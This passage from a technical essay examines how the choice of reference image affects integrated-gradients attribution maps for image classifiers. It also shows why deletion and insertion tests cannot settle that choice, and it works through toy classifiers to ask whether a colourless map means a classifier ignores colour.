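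This result does not require gradients. By completeness, the total credit between two blur widths equals the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two blurred copies, so anyone who can run the classifier can reproduce the result by blurring a photograph in steps and plotting the class score.

However, the plot shows when the output rises, which may be after a necessary cue appears. Suppose the output is colour strength times texture contrast, $f = c \times t$, with both equal to 1 in the photograph. The object is small and its surroundings are grey, so $c$ and $t$ are both close to 0 in the heavily blurred reference. On a straight path, the two cues rise together and each gets a credit of 1/2. On the blur path, the object's colour returns first, but $t$ is still 0, so the output stays at 0 and colour gets no credit. When the texture then appears, the output rises to 1 and texture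 gets all the credit.

Both calculations use the same image, classifier and reference, and the reference contains almost no colour. Changing the order in which the cues are introduced is enough to remove the credit given to colour. If the classifier added the two cues instead of multiplying them, the order would make no difference.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge a bias of this general kind, writing that integrated gradients leans towards colour, depending on the contrast with the reference, and that Blur Integrated Gradients leans towards shape. In their example, a photograph of a baboon, integrated gradients highlights the pink face and bottom when the reference is a greyscale copy, and the light parts when the reference is black. Blur Integrated Gradients highlights the head and limbs. A greyscale copy is in a sense the opposite of a blurred one, since it keeps outlines and texture but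 removes colour.

### From coarse to fine without blur

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the blur path for emphasising high-contrast edges, so that credit gathers along the object's silhouette. They show this only on example pictures, including a water tower, and are promoting a rival method, but their claim agrees with the calculation for the disc.

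Their own path also goes from coarse to fine, but it usually starts from an array of zeros. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits each colour channel of the difference between image and reference into simple patterns. Each pattern is the product of one vertical profile $u_i$ and one horizontal profile $v_i$, and its singular value $d_i$ measures its strength. The path adds the strongest patterns first:

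$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\, d_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The factor $\phi_i$ stays at 0 until $\alpha = (1 - \omega)(1 - d_i/d_1)$, then rises to 1 over a stretch of length $\omega$. Kim and colleagues use $\omega = 0.4$, so the strongest pattern enters between $\alpha = 0$ and 0.4, and one with a tenth of its strength enters between 0.54 and 0.94. With $\omega = 1$, all patterns enter together and the method becomes ordinary integrated gradients.

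Starting from zeros avoids a reference that keeps the photograph's colours, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method still has the problems of a fixed reference. They call their zero reference black, but since they used Torchvision networks, it may have been grey.

Colour can still lose credit because of the order in which cues arrive. A large coloured area belongs mostly to the strong patterns, and fine texture mostly to the weak ones. If colour enters before 0.4 and texture after 0.54, texture again gets all the credit for the classifier $c \times t$. Kim and colleagues consider it an advantage that credit accumulates only once the classifier recognises the object. This reduces noise, but it also favours whichever cue arrives last.

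Singular values do not always sort patterns by fineness either. If thin vertical stripes cover a whole picture, every row is identical, so the stripes and their average brightness form a single pattern and enter the path together, however thin the stripes are. Kim and colleagues say that the decomposition ranks patterns by strength, and that the link between strength and coarseness is only a tendency observed in natural images.

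### When the question is about detail

A blurred reference is the right choice for finding which details make a sharp photograph score higher than a blurred one. For example, it can help show what distinguishes a Maltese from other small white dogs, since they are all much the same colour. Removing a repeating detail takes a blur width of at least half its wavelength, which leaves less than 1% of its contrast.

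Xu and colleagues describe a container that a network correctly labelled "eggnog". Blur Integrated Gradients highlighted the packaging label, while two other methods highlighted the top of the container. They found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour, but without the label, as "water jug". This supports the blurred map with evidence from outside it, but also shows the map's limits, since the comparison kept colour and shape similar and does not establish whether the network needed them too.

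The retina example from Xu and colleagues is harder to interpret. Signs of diabetic eye disease include tiny dark dots and small pale deposits, and blur removes both. Integrated gradients with a noise reference also highlighted a bright spot caused by overexposure. Blur Integrated Gradients ignored the spot, which Xu and colleagues count in its favour. But an overexposed spot is a flat bright area, and such areas can lose their attribution on a blur path even if the network relies on them. If the network did respond to the spot, a doctor would want to know. Painting the spot in the colour of the surrounding retina and running the network again would test this better than either map.

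## Why removal tests cannot pick the right reference

Black, grey and blurred references each hide something different, and researchers usually use deletion and insertion tests to judge which map describes the classifier best. In these tests, they remove or restore pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how the output changes. Each removed pixel has to be replaced with a fill, and a map tends to score well when its reference resembles that fill.

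### How the tests work

The deletion test from Petsiuk and colleagues has four steps:

1. Rank all pixels by their scores in the relevance map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 1%, with a fill and run the classifier.
3. Replace the next group and run the classifier again, until only fill is left.
4. Plot the output against the fraction of pixels replaced and measure the area under the curve.

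A small area means the output fell early, so the top-ranked pixels mattered. The insertion test starts from an image of only fill and restores the pixels, highest-ranked first. Here a large area is better.

Removal tests don't require anyone to decide beforehand what a correct map looks like. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car partly by the road, a correct map highlights the road. That map would lose points in a comparison with a hand-drawn box around the car, but the deletion test would give it credit. This suggests a simple way to choose a reference, by making one map with each candidate and keeping the candidate that scores best.

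Petsiuk and colleagues also had to choose a fill, and they chose a different one for each test. They started the insertion test from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because an oval region restored on a plain canvas may look like a balloon. The blurred start also gave every method higher scores. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. These are sensible ways to make the output rise or fall quickly, but they don't establish what a missing pixel should look like.

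### Zeros and grey in a linear example

Suppose a classifier with two inputs computes $f = a + 2b$, and an image has $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0.6$, giving an output of 2.2. With a fill of zero, replacing $a$ lowers the output by 1.0 and replacing $b$ lowers it by 1.2, so $b$ ranks as more important. With a grey fill of 0.5, replacing $a$ lowers the output by 0.5 and replacing $b$ lowers it by 0.2, so $a$ ranks as more important.

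The table gives the test scores for both possible rankings. Each score is the average of the outputs after the first and second steps, which serves as the area under the curve.

| Fill | Deletion, *a* first | Deletion, *b* first | Insertion, *a* first | Insertion, *b* first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | **0.50** | 1.60 | **1.70** |
| 0.5 | **1.60** | 1.75 | **2.10** | 1.95 |

With a zero reference, integrated gradients assigns a credit of 1.0 to $a$ and 1.2 to $b$, so it ranks $b$ first. With a reference of 0.5, the credits are 0.5 and 0.2, so it ranks $a$ first. Whichever reference matches the fill value scores better on both tests, so using these tests to choose between the two references would only return the fill value chosen at the start.

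The same holds for any linear classifier. If $w_i$ is the weight of input $i$, $x'_i$ its reference value and $r_i$ its fill value, then

$$\text{credit}_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i), \qquad \text{drop}_i = w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

The best possible ranking sorts the inputs by their drops, and integrated gradients sorts them by their credits. The two orders always agree if the reference equals the fill, and they can agree by chance if it doesn't. In the example, $b$ comes first for any fill below 0.2 and $a$ comes first for any fill above it, so the tests cannot distinguish a reference of 0 from one of 0.1.

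Both rankings are correct, because $b$ contributes more to the output relative to zero and $a$ contributes more relative to grey. The choice of fill determines which comparison the test makes.

### Two propositions and a sign error

Picard and colleagues prove two propositions about linear classifiers. The first is that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the lowest possible deletion score when removed inputs are set to zero. Each input adds $w_i x_i$ to the output until the test removes it, so removing the inputs with the largest contributions first gives the lowest score, and all four methods rank inputs by $w_i x_i$.

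All four also use a zero reference here. With a grey reference, integrated gradients could drop out of the winners, as it does in the example.

For their other proposition, Picard and colleagues add random noise between 0 and 1 to each "removed" input instead of replacing it. They conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank the inputs of a linear classifier by $w_i$, now have the lowest deletion scores. But their proof has a sign reversed. The noise averages +0.5, so it raises the output whenever the weight is positive. Adding noise to an input earlier adds $0.5\,w_i$, on average, to more of the outputs, so the score is lowest when the inputs with the smallest weights are disturbed first.

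In the example, adding noise to $a$ first gives average outputs of 2.7 then 3.7, for a score of 3.20. Starting with $b$ gives 3.2 then 3.7, for a score of 3.45. Plain gradients rank $b$ first because its weight is larger, so they get the worse score. The proposition would be correct if the test subtracted the noise. If the noise averaged zero, the expected output would not change, and every ranking would tie.

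The main conclusion holds after the correction, because the best ranking still depends on the fill. It puts $b$ first with a zero fill and $a$ first with added noise.

### Eleven fills on ResNet-50

Picard and colleagues also ran the deletion test on ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared 11 fills:

- **Single colours:** zeros, a random colour, the mean or median colour of the data set, and the photograph's own average colour.
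- **Noise:** uniform or normally distributed random values.
- **Shuffled pixels:** pixels moved around within the whole photograph or within a small area.
- **Scrambled frequencies:** the photograph as a sum of waves, with either the strengths or the positions of the waves mixed up.

The methods' ranking changed greatly from one fill to another. Picard and colleagues kept every method at its default settings, so the changes came from the test, not the maps. They warn that someone could choose a fill to make a favoured method look good. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer, which they tested with nine fills and 6,000 maps.

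The linear example shows that insertion rankings can depend on the fill just as deletion rankings do. Across 14,000 maps for ResNet-50, the insertion rankings stayed much the same whatever the fill. For the transformer, they depended on it much more, though still slightly less than the deletion rankings did. The insertion test's design alone therefore does not explain the stability on ResNet-50.

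Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each image in the insertion and deletion tests was to the network, using the distance between the network's internal features for that image and for the most similar training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly familiar. Insertion starts from pure fill, and they argue that its scores mainly reflect how few pixels a map needs to produce an image familiar to the network.

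This is plausible, although some maps may be better with every fill, which would also produce stable rankings. The 80% also depends on how one separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Still, agreement between fills is weak evidence if most of it comes from images on which the network's output may mean little.

### A fill computed for each network

Every existing fill that Picard and colleagues tested either removed little information or made the image unfamiliar. Inpainting can also hide differences between maps. In one example, a scattered selection of pixels and a more structured one led to nearly the same reconstructed picture, and so to similar deletion scores.

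Their own proposal is to compute an image that produces no features in the network's second-to-last layer:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right)\right) \right\rVert^2$$

The formula treats the image as a sum of waves. Their strengths, $r$, stay fixed at their average over the data set, which gives the image a typical mix of coarse and fine detail. A computer adjusts only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the crests fall. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves into an image, and $f_\ell$ calculates the features in the second-to-last layer. If all these features are zero, the class scores equal the constants of the last layer.

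The results for nine networks looked very different, which suggests that an image can be empty for one network but not for another.

Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. The condition applies to the complete computed image, but the tests paste pieces of it into a photograph, where new borders and the remaining content also affect the features. The image achieves a better trade-off between removing information and staying familiar partly because the search controls the class scores and internal features on which the two measures depend. A better trade-off also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of maps is correct. If someone used the image as a reference for integrated gradients, any pixel that matched it would still get no credit.

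### Changing the reference as well as the fill

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared maps made with several references for 1,000 correctly classified photographs. It replaced the top-ranked pixels with either mean values or blurred values, then plotted the remaining class score as a fraction of the original. References drawn from the training data or from uniform random noise did better than most others with both kinds of replacement. The blurred reference did especially well when the test also blurred the pixels it removed, and in that case it matched the best references.

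The success of the other two references may have a similar cause. For a linear classifier, references from the training data act like the average training image and uniform noise acts like mid-grey, both of which are close to a fill of mean values. Deep networks are not linear, so this can only be part of the explanation, and it doesn't account for the good results with blurring. The article raises the question of whether noise references would do even better if the test replaced pixels with noise.

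The article also reports a test that removed a box around the map's centre of mass, because the neighbours of a single missing pixel reveal much about it. In this test, all the references scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. The article suggests this is because the main object is usually near the centre of the photograph, as is the centre of mass of a random map.

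Kim and colleagues compared three references on ResNet-18 with 500 ImageNet photographs. Their score, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. They tested integrated gradients, their own Spectral Integrated Gradients, and Guided Integrated Gradients, which follows a path chosen to avoid large gradients.

| Reference | Integrated gradients | Guided | Spectral |
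|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.156 | 0.254 | **0.345** |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | **0.332** | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | **0.314** |

For integrated gradients, the score nearly doubled when a blurred copy replaced the zeros. If the insertion half of the test started from a blurred canvas, as in the original version by Petsiuk and colleagues, the blurred reference had an advantage. But the other two methods did best with other references, the guided version with mean colour and the spectral one with zeros. The test therefore doesn't identify a best reference, even for one network and one set of photographs.

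The ranking of the methods also changes with the reference. With zeros, the spectral method leads ordinary integrated gradients by 0.189, but with the blurred copy it leads by only 0.010. With the mean colour, the guided method comes first. The results of a comparison in which every method uses zeros may therefore depend as much on that choice as on the methods.

The scores also give a clue to what the references looked like. If Kim and colleagues had used zeros after ImageNet rescaling and the average colour of the data set, the two references would have been identical and scored the same. Their scores differed, so either the zeros were really black or the mean colour came from each photograph separately.

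### When the reference makes little difference

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports that the choice of reference had much smaller effects on its own method. Myana, Jha and Wu tried 12 references on ResNet-101 and on EVA-02, a vision transformer. The insertion scores for the five constant references, which included zeros, ones and the mean colour, ranged only from 0.482 to 0.492 on ResNet-101 and from 0.587 to 0.591 on EVA-02.

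Their formula helps to explain this. At each step $k$ along the path, the method divides the change in output, $\delta f^{(k)}$, among the pixels according to their squared gradients:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}\;\delta f^{(k)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for input $i$ at that step, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the credit concentrates on large gradients. The formula has no factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that matches the reference can still receive credit. However, an input that the classifier ignores also receives some credit, because its gradient is zero and $e^0 = 1$. The credits still add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so they leave out whatever the reference contributes to the output.

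References made of noise or shuffled pixels had larger effects, which depended on the network. Myana and colleagues measured how well the highlighted area overlapped with the object. On EVA-02, replacing zeros with normally distributed noise reduced the overlap from 0.132 to 0.032. On ResNet-101, it fell only from 0.162 to 0.158.

A reference may also score better when it matches the fill. One of their tests measures accuracy as pixels are restored to a blurred copy. On both networks, the blurred reference scored higher than zeros in this test (0.911 to 0.891 and 0.672 to 0.661) but did worse than zeros in ordinary insertion and deletion. The evidence is weak, because an array of ones scored even higher on ResNet-101, at 0.688.

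Myana and colleagues argue that their comparisons with other methods hold because all the methods share one reference. This may not be enough, because Kim and colleagues' three methods also shared a reference within each row of the table, and the winner still changed from row to row. Myana and colleagues varied the reference only for their own method, so their results don't show how much a better reference would have helped the others.

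### Ranking pixels ignores the size of their scores

Myana and colleagues also point out that insertion and deletion tests use only the ranking of the pixels. A person looking at a map sees how bright each area is, which the tests ignore.

The red disc from the section on blur shows what can go wrong. The classifier in that example measures only average redness. With a grey reference, the map gives every pixel of the disc the same credit, but with a blurred reference it shows an outline.

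In a deletion test with a grey fill, the grey and blurred maps both get the best possible score. The blurred map gives the centre of the disc only about 1% of its usual credit, but this is still more than the background gets, so the test removes the whole disc first with either map. With a blurred fill, the blurred map scores better, even though it highlights the outline and makes a colour classifier appear to rely on shape. Blurring a pixel at the centre hardly changes its redness, so the best score comes from replacing the edge first, and the grey map does not rank the edge above the centre.

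(This assumes that the software ranks positive credits above negative ones. If it ranks by absolute value, the ring outside the disc moves ahead of the centre, and the outline map loses the test with a grey fill.)

### Retraining after removal

One response to these problems is to train a network on the altered images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a test of this kind by Hooker and colleagues, called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). They remove the top-ranked pixels from all training and test images, train a new network on the result and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones could not replace. Unfamiliar patches can no longer explain the fall, because the new network was trained on images containing the fill.

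Kim and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, replacing removed pixels with mean values. After they removed half the pixels according to their spectral maps, accuracy dropped to about 30%, lower than with any other method they tried.

The main objection is that the test examines a different network. Suppose a network recognises robins only by the red breast. A correct map highlights the breast, so the test removes the breast from every picture. A network retrained on these pictures can learn to use the beak and the brown back instead. Its accuracy then barely falls, and the map gets a poor score although it was right about the original network. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* makes this argument with two correlated features. ROAR can show which pixels hold information that is hard to replace, but that is a fact about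 the data. It also takes a lot of computation, because each map method and each proportion of removed pixels requires new training.

Retraining does not remove the need for a fill either. A grey fill leaves the colour of a grey elephant in place, and the new network can use it, so a map that correctly ranked that colour as important would get little credit. The shape of the filled area can also reveal the class, which Kim and colleagues mention as a known weakness of insertion and deletion tests. Retraining could make this leak worse, because the new network can learn that an elephant-shaped patch means "elephant".

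### Subtracting one test from the other

Blücher and colleagues found that the ranking of six methods depended on the fill. They proposed a remedy that needs less computation, the symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, and they reported more consistent rankings with it. DiffID, the score in Kim and colleagues' comparison, uses the same subtraction.

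Picard and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 with 12 methods and 10 fills, and the rankings still changed with the fill. They attribute their disagreement with Blücher and colleagues to the earlier study's fills, which removed relatively little information.

The linear example shows why subtraction cannot solve the problem in general. With a zero fill, the ranking that starts with $b$ has a combined score of 1.2, higher than the 1.0 for the ranking that starts with $a$. With a grey fill, the order reverses, and the scores are 0.2 and 0.5. Subtraction cancels anything that the fill adds equally to both curves, but for a given fill the same ranking is best on both tests, so it is also best on the combined score. Subtraction may well give consistent rankings across mild fills, but a researcher still has to justify using only those.

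## Does a map without colour show that the classifier ignores colour?

A relevance map of a ripe tomato might highlight the stem and the glints on the skin but leave the broad red areas blank. Someone who sees it may conclude that the classifier ignores colour. That conclusion relies on five premises:

1. The reference image does not contain the colour cue.
2. If colour earned credit, the map would show it.
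3. The classifier's output for the reference is the output it gives when colour is absent.
4. If a cue earns no credit, the classifier does not use it.
5. What holds for this photograph holds for others.

Simple examples show how each premise can fail.

### The reference may still contain colour

A blurred copy of a red tomato is still red, so a map made with a blurred reference can't show that the classifier ignores colour. That redness is easy to see in the reference, but even a faint trace of colour could matter. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots a network's output along the path from the reference to a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so a faint version of the photograph scores almost as highly as the original. The path changes the whole picture, not just its colour. But if a network responds to colour alone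 in the same way, the score for a reference with a tenth of the tomato's redness could already include most of colour's contribution, and the map would leave that part out.

### Credits can cancel in the display

In the two-pixel classifier, which adds a colour term and a contrast term, the dark pixel's credits for colour and brightness nearly cancelled when the reference was black. With a slightly brighter reference of 1/30, they are +0.8 and −0.8 and cancel exactly. A map that adds the two credits leaves the dark pixel blank and gives the bright pixel the whole 3.4.

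Photographs store red, green and blue values instead of colour and brightness, but the scores for these channels can cancel too. Suppose a classifier outputs the red value minus the blue value. With a black reference, a light grey pixel with 0.8 in every channel gets +0.8 for red, −0.8 for blue and a total of zero. The total is correct, because a grey pixel is neither reddish nor bluish. But the classifier's output depends entirely on the difference between red and blue, so the zero doesn't show that it ignores colour.

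Showing the channels separately reveals both cancellations. Sarpong and Commey ask anyone who publishes a map to state how they turned the scores into a picture, including whether they kept the signs, took absolute values, added scores together, clipped them or applied a threshold.

### A colourless picture can be evidence

A greyscale copy of a photograph contains no colour, but its greyness may still affect a classifier's score. Suppose many of the steam locomotives in the training data come from old black-and-white photographs. In a modern picture of a red locomotive, the red paint adds 0.3 to the class score. In the greyscale copy, the black-and-white look adds 0.3 instead. The two pictures get the same score, so the credits sum to zero, although the classifier responds to colour in both.

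Uniform references have the same problem, since networks often confidently assign a plain grey or black rectangle to some class. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe a similar problem outside image classification. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified form of convection. In the original units, an input of zeros is a valid starting point for the equations, but the system never reaches that state in its normal course. Scores measured against zero therefore compare a forecast with the network's output for a state that doesn't normally occur.

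### A cue can matter without earning credit

Even a suitable reference and a complete display don't guarantee that a cue without credit is a cue without influence. Let $c$ be the strength of colour in a picture and $t$ the strength of texture, and suppose the classifier computes

$$f = \min(1,\ c + t)$$

In the photograph, colour and texture both equal 1. With a greyscale copy as the reference, colour rises from 0 to 1 along the path while texture stays at 1. The output is 1 throughout, so colour gets no credit. The reference does lack colour, no contributions have cancelled, and the classifier does output 1 for a picture without colour. Yet the classifier uses colour, because it would also output 1 for a picture with colour and no texture, so removing texture alone wouldn't change the output either.

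A cue can also get no credit even when the classifier needs it. Suppose the output is the smaller of the colour and texture strengths, $f = \min(c, t)$, and the photograph has $c = 0.9$ and $t = 0.4$. If the reference lacks both cues, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, so texture gets 0.4 and colour gets 0. But removing the colour would lower the output from 0.4 to 0.

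Shrikumar and colleagues show how this zero can arise inside a network, which may compute the minimum as

$$\min(c, t) = c - \max(0,\ c - t)$$

Colour then contributes +0.9 to the output directly and −0.9 through the subtracted term, and DeepLIFT's simpler rule adds these to zero. Displaying the channels separately would not help, because the cancellation happens inside the network. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a rule called RevealCancel. It averages the effect of a unit's positive contributions with and without the negative ones, and does the same for the negative contributions. In this example, it credits each cue with 0.2.

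These examples involve three different claims about a classifier and colour:

- It uses colour if changing the colour changes its output for at least some pictures.
- It needs colour in a particular photograph if removing the colour lowers the output.
- It is sensitive to colour in that photograph if a slight change in colour changes the output.

| Classifier | Photograph | Uses colour | Needs colour | Sensitive to colour |
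|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c + t$ | $c = 1$, $t = 1$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $\min(1, c + t)$ | $c = 1$, $t = 1$ | yes | no | no |
| $\min(c, t)$ | $c = 0.9$, $t = 0.4$ | yes | yes | no |
| $4c(1 - c)$ | $c = 1$ | yes | no | yes |

The classifier in the last row responds most strongly to colours of medium strength. Its output is 0 for both the vivid photograph and a colourless copy, but fading the photograph slightly would raise it. Integrated gradients with the colourless copy as the reference attributes nothing to colour, because the output rises over the first half of the path and falls by the same amount over the second half.

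Higgs and colleagues measured how much sensitivity and credit can differ in their forecasting network. The signed scores from plain gradients had almost no correlation (−0.08 to 0.02) with those from methods that implicitly use a zero reference. The correlation between absolute values reached 0.35, so dropping the signs made the two kinds of score look more alike than they were. The network has only three inputs, so the exact correlations may not hold for image classifiers.

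It is also risky to infer that a classifier uses a feature because a map gives that feature credit. *Feature salience* (2026) tested five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, on pictures with a watermark. Some of the networks had learned from data in which the watermark was related to the class, some from data in which it was unrelated, and some from pictures without watermarks. All five methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network, and the maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter. The watermark may still have shifted the networks' outputs, so the maps weren't necessarily wrong. But a bright area in a map is weak evidence that a classifier has learned to use what is in that area to tell classes apart.

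### Other photographs and other classes

Even a correct conclusion about one photograph may not apply to the next. With the classifier $\min(1, c + t)$, removing the colour from a sharp photograph with $t = 1$ leaves the output at 1, but removing it from an out-of-focus photograph with $c = 1$ and $t = 0$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. Someone who made maps only for sharp photographs would never discover this, however many they made.

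A map also explains only one output, usually the score of one class. Suppose a network's raw score for "lemon" depends only on shape and is 4 for any lemon-shaped fruit. Its score for "lime" is 2 if that fruit is yellow and 6 if it is green. A map for "lemon" attributes none of the score to colour, whichever reference is used, although colour alone determines whether the network classifies the fruit as "lemon" or "lime".

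Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting, from each input's contribution to a class, its average contribution to all classes. If the reference is a copy of the lemon recoloured green, yellow contributes 0 to "lemon" and −4 to "lime". The average is −2, so the corrected credit for "lemon" is +2. With 1,000 classes, the same change in one other class's score would shift the average by only 0.004. Explaining the difference between the two scores, "lemon" minus "lime", would give colour the full credit of 4.

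A general claim about colour needs evidence from many photographs, such as the classifier's accuracy on a whole data set with the colour removed. But a few checks on the original photograph can show whether the blank area means what it seems to mean.

### Checks on a single photograph

The easiest check is to compare the outputs for the photograph and the reference. For the classifier $\min(1, c + t)$ with a greyscale reference, both are 1. The map is blank because the outputs do not differ, so it does not show what produces the output of 1.

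Another check is to change the reference. Swapping black for white helps little with a question about colour, because neither has any. Two references that differ only in colour work better, such as a blurred copy of the image and a greyscale version of that copy. The two-pixel classifier scores the blurred copy at 1.6 and the greyscale version at 0. Colour gets no credit when the blurred copy is the reference, but with the greyscale version as the reference, each pixel gets 0.8 for colour and 0.9 for brightness.

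Changing the reference can still miss cues that replace each other. For $\min(1, c + t)$, a greyscale reference and a blurred reference both produce a blank map, which could suggest that neither colour nor texture matters. To rule this out, one has to remove both cues together. This requires four versions of the photograph:

1. The original.
2. A copy without colour, in which each pixel becomes a grey of the same brightness.
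3. A copy without fine detail, made by blurring the original.
4. A copy without either, made by blurring the greyscale copy.

The greys have to match the brightness of the original colours, because otherwise the edit also changes the contrast. Setting saturation to zero in the HSB (hue, saturation, brightness) colour scheme turns pure yellow and pure blue into the same white, so a blue shape on a yellow background would disappear. Weighting red, green and blue light by about 0.21, 0.72 and 0.07 avoids this, because yellow becomes a light grey and blue a dark one. Even with these weights, a red shape on an equally bright green background vanishes, so the copy loses an outline as well as the colour. The blur has to be wide enough to remove the texture in question.

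### Reading the four outputs

The table gives the outputs for four simple classifiers. The last column contains the interaction

$$I = f_{ct} - f_t - f_c + f_0$$

where the subscripts name the cues that remain: $f_{ct}$ is the output for the original, $f_t$ for the copy without colour, $f_c$ for the copy without fine detail and $f_0$ for the copy without either.

| Classifier | Original | Without colour | Without fine detail | Without either | Interaction |
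|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pixel classifier | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| $\min(1, c + t)$, with $c = t = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $\min(c, t)$, with $c = 0.9$, $t = 0.4$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Texture alone, with $t = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is the effect of colour when fine detail is present, $f_{ct} - f_t$, minus its effect when fine detail is absent, $f_c - f_0$. For the two-pixel classifier, both effects are 1.6, so the cues add. A negative interaction means the cues can partly or wholly replace each other. With $\min(1, c + t)$, for example, colour adds 1 to the output for a blurred picture but nothing for a detailed one. A positive interaction means colour contributes more when detail is present, as in a classifier that needs both.

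The two-pixel classifier uses colour and the texture classifier does not, but both have an interaction of zero, so a zero interaction does not mean that colour is unimportant. If a classifier ignores colour, removing the colour should not change its output for either the detailed picture or the blurred one. Of the four classifiers, only the texture classifier meets both conditions.

Raw scores are best because converting them to probabilities can create an interaction. If the only other class always has a raw score of 0, softmax turns the two-pixel classifier's outputs into probabilities of about 0.97, 0.86, 0.83 and 0.50. The interaction is then −0.22, as if colour and texture could partly replace each other. Shrikumar and colleagues also recommend raw scores, because the upper limit on a probability distorts credits. In their example, the output is 0.5 for the reference. A single input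 that adds 50 to the raw score gets a credit of 0.5, but two inputs that each add 100 get only 0.25 each.

Four pictures are also only enough to test two cues. Suppose the output is $\min(1, c + t + s)$, where $s$ is the strength of the shape cue, and all three strengths are 1. The outline of a large object survives blurring and greyscale conversion, so all four outputs are 1, and the classifier seems to ignore colour even though colour alone would give an output of 1. Testing three cues takes eight pictures, one for each combination, and removing shape takes a stronger edit, such as shuffling tiles.

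### When the edited copies look unnatural

A blurred greyscale tomato may be out of distribution, so the classifier's output for it may mean little. If the two-pixel classifier's output were 0.5 lower for such a picture just because the picture was unusual, the fourth output and the interaction would both be −0.5. Cues whose effects add would then seem to replace each other.

As a precaution, a researcher can remove the same cue in several ways, such as making the tomato grey, recolouring it green like an unripe tomato, or shifting its hue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), which tests attribution methods on pictures with known changes, shifts the hue only within a stripe, so it is clear which pixels changed. The recoloured copies avoid the look of a black-and-white photograph, but a new hue can be evidence for another class. Changing the hue in HSB can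 also alter how bright the colour looks. If the output stays the same for the grey, green and hue-shifted copies, a side effect of one edit is less likely to be hiding the influence of colour.

Higgs and colleagues raise a similar concern about weather models, where changing one variable on its own can produce an impossible atmosphere. They propose changing physically linked variables together. The equivalent for photographs would be recolouring a whole tomato rather than scattered pixels. This makes the test more realistic but shows less precisely where the colour matters.

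### Different questions or better references?

Some researchers would object that none of these maps is wrong, because each compares the photograph with a different reference and so measures something different. Shrikumar and colleagues, who leave the choice of reference to the user, say that using several references may sometimes be best. Higgs and colleagues conclude that what every attribution measures depends on the reference.

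Their clearest example comes from Mamalakis and colleagues, who trained a network to estimate a year's global mean temperature from a map of that year's temperatures. With a reference of 0 °C everywhere, the explanation covers why the estimate is 15.4 °C instead of 0 °C, and attributes much of the difference to the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the reference, it covers why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and attributes the difference to land and mid-latitude oceans. With 2025 as the reference, it covers why 2022 was 0.3 °C cooler, and the attributions are small. Higgs and colleagues consider all three references defensible.

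The objection is right about the maps, but it does not justify the conclusion about the tomato. The temperature researchers can state each comparison in words and draw a conclusion that matches it. A blurred reference can also be used to answer a precise question, namely why the sharp tomato scores higher than the blurred one. It cannot be used to find out whether the classifier uses colour, because the blurred tomato is still red.

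The opposing view is that some references represent missing information better than others. Morasso and colleagues want the reference to lie on the decision boundary between the classes, resemble the training data, and be the closest such point to the input. They want to avoid paths that cross the boundary several times, which they say corrupt the credits. Their algorithm finds candidates by moving an example back and forth between the classes, in smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5. The user then picks the candidate closest to the input. On simulated brain images, a reference chosen this way gave only positive credits, while a random one gave both positive and negative ones.

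The closest reference is a poor choice for testing whether a classifier ignores colour. Suppose a classifier has the raw score $c + t$ and a decision boundary at $c + t = 1$. A picture with $c = 0.9$ and $t = 0.3$ has its closest boundary point at $c = 0.8$ and $t = 0.2$, so each cue gets a credit of 0.1. A picture with the two strengths exchanged also gives each cue 0.1. The map shows which changes would bring the picture to the boundary, but it is the same for a vivid picture and a strongly textured one. In any linear classifier with two classes, the closest reference never gives an input a negative credit for the predicted class. The positive credits in the brain maps are therefore weak evidence that the reference is right. Morasso and colleagues recognise that the choice of reference affects the signs and recommend looking at the gradients and the distances separately. They tested the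 method only on synthetic data.

Researchers also disagree about which references represent absence well. Sarpong and Commey call the zero reference "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or mean image. Higgs and colleagues call zero a natural reference for image classification, because pixels near zero are often background. That is reasonable for white digits on black but not for a killer whale. A blurred reference fails for the tomato because it keeps the tomato's colour, which a black reference removes. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which Sarpong and Commey cite for their advice, reaches no conclusion about which reference is best.

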